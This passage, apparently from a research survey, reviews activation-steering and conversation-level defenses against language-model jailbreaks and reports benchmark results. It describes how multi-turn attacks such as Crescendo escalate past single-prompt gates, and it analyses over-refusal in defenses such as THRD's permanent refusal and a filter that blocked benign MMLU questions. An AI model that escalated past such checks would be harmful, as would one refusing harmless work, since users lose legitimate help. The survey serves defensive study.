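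### Results with two gates

GSAE steers along many directions at once. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. During training, each direction f incurs a penalty of

Σ A_uv·(f_u/√k_u − f_v/√k_v)²

where f_u is the weight that the direction gives to neuron u, A_uv measures how similarly neurons u and v respond across prompts, and k_u is the total strength of neuron u's links. The penalty is large when a direction treats closely linked neurons very differently. Out of the whole dictionary, the team kept about 5,200 directions, or 2%, based on how smoothly they vary across linked neurons, how well they predict harm and how much they change the model's answers.

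The main tests used the base version of Llama 3 8B. The first three columns of results show the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of safe prompts refused.

| Version | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | XSTest | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −8.2 | −7.9 | −0.2 | 79.4% |
| Steering at every token | 61.7 | 62.5 | 58.6 | 65.7% |
| Prompt gate only | 69.9 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 72.6% |
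| Prompt and answer gates | 78.9 | 74.1 | 77.3 | 74.7% |

Adding the answer gate to the prompt gate improved the difference by 6 to 9 points. Yeon and colleagues attribute this to turning steering off once the answer is safe, whereas the prompt gate alone steers the whole answer. But the steering directions mattered more than the answer gate. With both gates, directions from an ordinary sparse autoencoder scored 58.8 on JailbreakBench, 20 points below GSAE.

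Even with both gates, math accuracy was almost five points lower than without steering. The system doesn't steer on prompts that score below 0.30, so some math problems must have scored at least that high.

With GSAE, the model refused 87% of optimized-suffix attacks, 88% of AutoDAN attacks and 83% of TAP attacks. It refused 52% of adaptive attacks when the attacker had access to the steering directions and thresholds, and 71% when the attacker had access to neither. The time before the first token rose from 120 to 147 milliseconds, and generation slowed from 208 to 171 tokens per second.

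GSAE's second gate can correct unnecessary steering, but it never monitors answers to prompts that score below 0.30, so it can't catch an attack that the first gate has passed as safe. Liu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often lie close to harmless ones, so some attacks may score this low. Monitoring every answer would close the gap but require more computation and cause more false alarms.

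### Steering the first few reasoning steps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a defense can also act during those steps. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, tested six open models that reason about text and images. Training a model to reason can make it less safe. On Hades, a set of image-based jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69% against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it.

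The SafeThink defense uses a separate reward model to score the safety of each reasoning step. If a step scores below the threshold, the system discards it, inserts the words "Wait, think safely", and has the model write the step again. SafeThink therefore steers with text instead of a vector, and its trigger doesn't read hidden states.

SafeThink lowered attack success on Hades from 69.1% to 5.7% for R1-Onevision. On JailbreakV-28K, another set of jailbreaks, the rate for LlamaV-o1 fell from 63.3% to 5.7%. Accuracy on MathVista, a visual math test, fell only from 65.2% to 65.0%.

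To find out when steering was needed, the team allowed it only during the first m reasoning steps. In three combinations of model and benchmark, attack success fell sharply within the first three steps and then levelled off. Later steps usually stayed safe without further intervention.

More attempts alone didn't have this effect. Two attempts at the next step could be enough to reach the threshold with the inserted words, but without them even the safest of 20 fell below it. Inserting "Wait, think again" didn't work, so the model seems to need an explicit reference to safety. The team chose the wording using 500 examples from the four benchmarks it also used for testing, so the wording may work less well on other attacks.

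It is unclear whether a steering vector would have the same lasting effect. The inserted words remain in the context while the model writes the rest of its reasoning, but a vector added for only a few steps leaves no text behind. Steering early with a vector has some support. Xiong and colleagues found that compliance steering had its largest effect on the first few answer tokens, and *ALTSTEER* starts with a strong push toward refusal that fades as the model writes. However, Falcon-Mamba began many of its answers to role-play attacks with a disclaimer and then complied, even with steering at every token.

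### Attacks that a gate reads as harmless

In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra argues that defenses that check only the prompt cannot detect prefilled answers, and proposes a probe on the first answer tokens. But in a note added in November 2026, Mitra says errors in the evaluation code leave all the paper's empirical results unsupported, including those for the proposed probe and the comparison with Llama Guard 3 described earlier.

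According to the note, a theoretical argument still holds. A gate that intervenes only when a hidden state differs enough from harmless ones will miss an attack whose hidden state it classifies as harmless. Checking every token doesn't help as long as the gate keeps classifying the hidden states as harmless.

Almost by definition, this is true of any gate, including Mitra's own probe on the answer, so the argument gives no reason to prefer monitoring the answer over checking the prompt. Monitoring may still be harder to evade, because an attacker has to keep many hidden states looking harmless while the model writes something harmful. Experiments are needed to show how much harder.

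It is also unclear whether prefilled answers produce hidden states that look harmless, because Mitra's evidence that they do was among the withdrawn results. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* offers limited evidence that these states carry a readable signal, since a probe could often predict whether the model would refuse or comply after a prefilled opening. Steering restored few refusals in that study, so stopping the answer may work better than steering it. A direct test would run the same gate on harmful requests with and without prefilled openings, and on harmless requests with equally compliant openings to measure false alarms.

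## Do the triggers catch harm that builds up over several turns?

Triggers built for single prompts often miss harm that builds up over several turns. Defenses that track the whole conversation can stop many multi-turn attacks, but researchers have hardly tested them on long harmless conversations, where they seem most likely to raise false alarms. None of the conversation-level systems covered here uses hidden states to trigger refusal steering.

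### Why escalation is hard to detect

Crescendo, a widely studied multi-turn attack, builds on the model's own answers. In one example, the user asks how the Finns defended themselves in the Winter War, then about homemade defenses, then about Molotov cocktails, and finally asks, "how did they make them?" No single message contains a request for instructions to build a weapon, and the last one refers to the Molotov cocktails only as "them."

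A trigger that reads each message separately therefore has little to detect. A probe on the model's hidden states has more information, because the hidden states at the last message depend on everything before it. But if the probe was trained only on single prompts, the conversation may move those states into a region that it classifies as harmless.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested this on Llama 3 8B. They took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The model read the last k questions and their answers, from k = 1 up to the full conversation.

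The probe, a small neural network, classified each token of the final answer as harmful or benign from the token's hidden state. The team trained it on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn exchanges, and it was over 99% accurate on held-out data of the same kind.

The answer's wording stayed the same throughout, but the probe classified fewer of its tokens as harmful as k increased. This share usually dropped sharply as soon as the model read one earlier exchange. With the full conversation, the answer's hidden states were closer to those of the benign examples than to those of the harmful ones. When the team replaced the conversation with a direct request, such as one for a Molotov cocktail manual, the share of harmful tokens rose again.

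Putting the whole conversation into a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect doesn't depend on the model treating the earlier answers as its own. Hiding those answers from the model while it wrote the final one raised the share of harmful answers in some conversations but hardly changed it in others, where the user's questions probably mattered more.

These results may explain why circuit breakers, a strong defense against single-turn attacks, failed against multi-turn ones. Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's hidden states when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier tests, they cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. But automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers, compared with 64.2% against the original. A steering gate trained on similar single-turn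 data would probably have the same weakness, though the team didn't test one.

The evidence on hidden states comes from five conversations, one attack and two versions of one model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that the probe may respond to some difference other than harm between single-turn and multi-turn text.

Their experiment suggests that scoring a draft answer again without the earlier conversation might reveal harm that the context had hidden. But this check would also flag the same answer when a history student had asked for it.

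### Gradients in real conversations

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, found similar problems with a different internal signal. They used GradSafe, which pairs a prompt x with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and computes how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Its score is

S(x) = cos(∇L(x), g_unsafe)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient for the prompt, restricted to weights that matter for safety, and g_unsafe is the average gradient for known unsafe prompts. To adapt GradSafe to conversations, the team joined every run of W consecutive user messages, scored each run, and kept the highest score.

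They compared 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks with 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar length. They also ran Crescendo against Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 149 attacks that succeeded. The table shows the AUROC for separating each group of attacks from the WildChat conversations.

| User messages scored together | Human-written attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
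| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. Crescendo's questions are polite and neutral, while real users sometimes write emotional or provocative messages. GradSafe reads only the user's messages, but in a Crescendo attack the harmful content appears in the model's answers. Llama Guard 3 did even worse on the same messages, with an AUROC of 0.15 for runs of three, so the missing answers are probably a large part of the problem.

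Longer runs of messages reduced detection of the human-written attacks too. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal, much as harmless sentences dilute a probe's average over a long prompt. But the best amount of context depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, scoring all the messages together worked best, although the AUROC was only 0.59.

The choice of benign conversations mattered even more. Runs of three messages gave an AUROC of 0.98 against 183 conversations that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. The best threshold for that test flagged 9% of these synthetic conversations but 91% of the real ones from WildChat. Some of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, so a few of those alarms may have been correct, but the threshold would still be useless in practice.

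### The path of a conversation

Another approach ignores the content of individual messages and measures how the conversation moves. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, convert each message into a vector vᵢ with a separate text encoder, so the method needs no access to the chatbot's hidden states. The vectors form a path, which the team describes with measures such as its total length and the distance between its ends:

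L = Σ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖ and D = ‖v_N − v₁‖

The ratio D/L measures how direct the path is. In a made-up two-dimensional example, a conversation that moves from (0, 0) through (1, 0) and (2, 0) to (3, 0) has L = 3 and D = 3, so the ratio is 1. A conversation that moves from (0, 0) through (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 1) also has L = 3, but D = 1, so the ratio is about 0.33. An attacker who steers steadily toward a goal might take a more direct path than someone who is chatting.

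The team generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models and trained classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.99, but almost all of this performance came from the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight.

The early turns only weakly predicted whether an attack would succeed. When the team used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61. In the best six-turn version, about 32% of the attacks the classifier flagged went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all attacks in that set.

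The experiment tests whether an attack will succeed, not whether a conversation is an attack. It included no benign conversations, so it gives no false-positive rate. A teacher guiding a student step by step toward a difficult idea might follow a path as direct as an attacker's.

### Adding up the risk

A defense can carry information between turns with a running score, as TrajGuard does between tokens. Suppose a probe gives each message a harm probability pₜ, and the defense computes

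Sₜ = 0.8·Sₜ₋₁ + pₜ

The factor 0.8 makes older messages count less. In this invented example, a per-turn trigger fires if p is above 0.7, and an accumulated trigger fires if S is above 1.4. An attacker moves from the history of car theft toward instructions for stealing a particular model. A nurse asks a long series of questions about drug overdoses.

| Turn | Attacker's p | Attacker's S | Nurse's p | Nurse's S |
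|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.51 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| 6 | – | – | 0.35 | 1.29 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.35 | 1.38 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.35 | 1.46 |

The per-turn trigger misses the attack because no message scores above 0.7. The accumulated trigger catches it at turn 5, but it also stops the nurse at turn 8, although none of her messages scored more than half the per-turn threshold. If p stays constant, S approaches p/(1 − 0.8), or 5p, so a steady score above 0.28 will activate the accumulated trigger if the conversation lasts long enough.

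Raising the threshold to 1.8 would protect the nurse, whose score can never exceed 1.75, but it would also let the attacker through. A weighted average, which divides each S by the sum of its weights, would work better. It keeps the nurse at 0.35 and gives the attacker 0.45 at turn 5, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them. The margin is small, however, and a nurse whose questions became more specific could also cross the threshold. A builder would need to set the threshold using long benign conversations about sensitive subjects.

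### The neural barrier function

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) learn from data how to update the running state instead of using a fixed formula. Their method, which they call safety steering, filters the user's messages before they reach the model rather than changing the model's activations, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-4o. *BarrierSteer* uses the same idea from control theory to steer hidden states.

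A separate text encoder converts the user's k-th message into a vector uₖ. One small neural network then updates the conversation's state, a list of 768 numbers:

xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

The state starts at zero. During training, another network predicts the model's reply from the state, which encourages the state to track where the conversation is going. Once trained, the filter updates the state using only the user's messages.

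A further network predicts how a judge would score the model's next answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is unsafe. The team defines

h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = P(5) − max(P(1), P(2), P(3), P(4))

and blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0. With η = 0, this happens when 5 is the most likely score. A larger η makes the filter stricter. The neural barrier function is the highest value of h + η over all the messages a user might plausibly send next. If it is below zero, no such message should lead to an unsafe answer. In practice, the filter checks only the message that the user actually sent.

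Training also penalizes states from which the next message could lead to an unsafe answer, except near the end of an attack. In one example, an attacker discusses heist films for five turns and then asks for a plan. h is −0.56 at the first turn and 0.0002 at the sixth, so the filter blocks the request. A reworded request has an h of −0.0009 and gets through. With η = 0.001, the filter would have blocked it too.

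The team trained the filter on attacks against GPT-3.5 and tested it on several other models. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. All three attacks are multi-turn.

| Setting | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | Opposite-day success | MMLU accuracy | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 45.0% | 40.5% | 66.0% | 7.8% |
| η = 0 | 12.0% | 36.0% | 31.0% | 64.5% | 8.7% |
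| η = 0.001 | 4.0% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 46.7% | 9.6% |

The strict setting gives much better protection, but it blocked about 29% of the MMLU questions that Llama would have answered correctly. Hu, Robey and Liu attribute this to unfamiliar general-knowledge questions asked without context. The problem barely shows up on XSTest, and scores on MT-Bench, a set of short everyday conversations, fell only from 7.96 to 7.42 out of 10.

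The filter also worked on attack types missing from its training data. A version trained without ActorAttack and Opposite-day reduced their success rates to 17.5% and 15.0%.

An outside test was less favorable. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran the filter on Llama 3.1 8B against seven multi-turn attacks. Average attack success fell from 74.9% to 50.6%, but the results varied widely by attack. Success fell from 86.7% to 7.5% for ICON, which places the request in an authoritative context, but only from 90.8% to 85.8% for X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and revise the attack. The share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the model fully answered also dropped, from 93.2% to 82.5%. The team was testing a rival to its own defense. A higher η would probably have blocked more attacks, but the model would also have fully answered fewer harmless prompts.

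### THRD

THRD, which Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, present as a defense that needs no training, uses prompts to make a language model assess the conversation. It gives the current message a risk score R from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation as a whole is unsafe and whether the model's last answer could help someone cause harm. The combined score is

F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4)·Ω

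where Ω is zero if both judgments from the previous turn were favorable and positive otherwise. If Ω = 2.4, for example, a mild message with R = 2 gets a score of 2 + 0.75 × 2.4 = 3.8. The same message would score 2 in a conversation with no earlier warnings. The past counts less as R rises, because a blatantly harmful message needs no supporting evidence.

The model answers normally if F is 2 or lower, answers with extra safety instructions if F is above 2 but no more than 3.5, and refuses if F is higher. After one refusal, it refuses every later message in the conversation.

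On HarmBench requests, THRD lowered X-Teaming's success rate from 86.7% to 1.6% in Llama 3 8B and from 100% to 4.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama, the rate was 33.3% when THRD assessed only the current message, without judging the conversation or the last answer. It was 5.2% when THRD kept both of those judgments but not permanent refusal.

Judging the whole conversation helped THRD, but Sheta and colleagues found that more context usually hurt detection on Llama. THRD uses a language model to interpret the history, including the chatbot's answers, while their detector joined the user's messages into one text and computed a single gradient. History seems more useful when the detector can interpret how the messages relate to one another.

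THRD adds about 15 seconds to each turn with Qwen and 22 seconds with Llama on a single consumer graphics card, which is too slow for most chatbots. It raised refusals of safe XSTest questions by only 2.8 percentage points in both models, but XSTest consists of single questions, so it doesn't measure how often the risk from earlier turns and the permanent refusal would make THRD refuse safe requests in longer conversations.

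This could affect many harmless conversations. THRD adds a penalty when F rises over three turns, and its formula also counts three equal scores as a rise. If the nurse's questions all scored 2, the penalty would move her from normal to restricted answers at the third turn. Permanent refusal makes any mistake worse. If each message in a harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of triggering permanent refusal, about 18% of 20-message conversations would end that way. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too cautious for general use.

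### Reasoning about the conversation

Miah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to do a similar analysis itself. Before each reply, their model, TRACE, lists signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then scores both a benign and a hostile interpretation of the conversation and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse. Scoring the benign interpretation is meant to protect users like the nurse.

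TRACE reduced the average success rate of the seven attacks to 14.5%. For the two attack types not in its training data, the rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%. TRACE detected signs of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% by the seventh, but in almost no benign conversations. Its analysis averaged 251 tokens per turn in benign conversations.

TRACE fully answered about 93% of safe prompts, as many as the original model. These were again single prompts, so the result doesn't show how often TRACE would refuse during a long discussion of a sensitive subject.

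### Combining conversation triggers with steering

None of these systems has a hidden-state trigger for refusal steering, with both parts tested on held-out conversations. GradSafe uses the model's internals but only detects attacks. The neural barrier function and TRACE both worked on unfamiliar types of multi-turn attack, but the barrier function filters messages using text embeddings and TRACE relies on fine-tuning.

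A builder could test the combination by training a probe on hidden states from whole conversations and turning on refusal steering when an accumulated score crosses a threshold. The test would need attack families that the probe had not been trained on, along with long benign conversations about subjects such as medicine, crime and war. It should also continue after the first refusal, because that refusal becomes part of the conversation that the probe scores at the next turn. The refusal might keep the score high after the user has moved on to a harmless question, or lower it enough for the attacker to try again.
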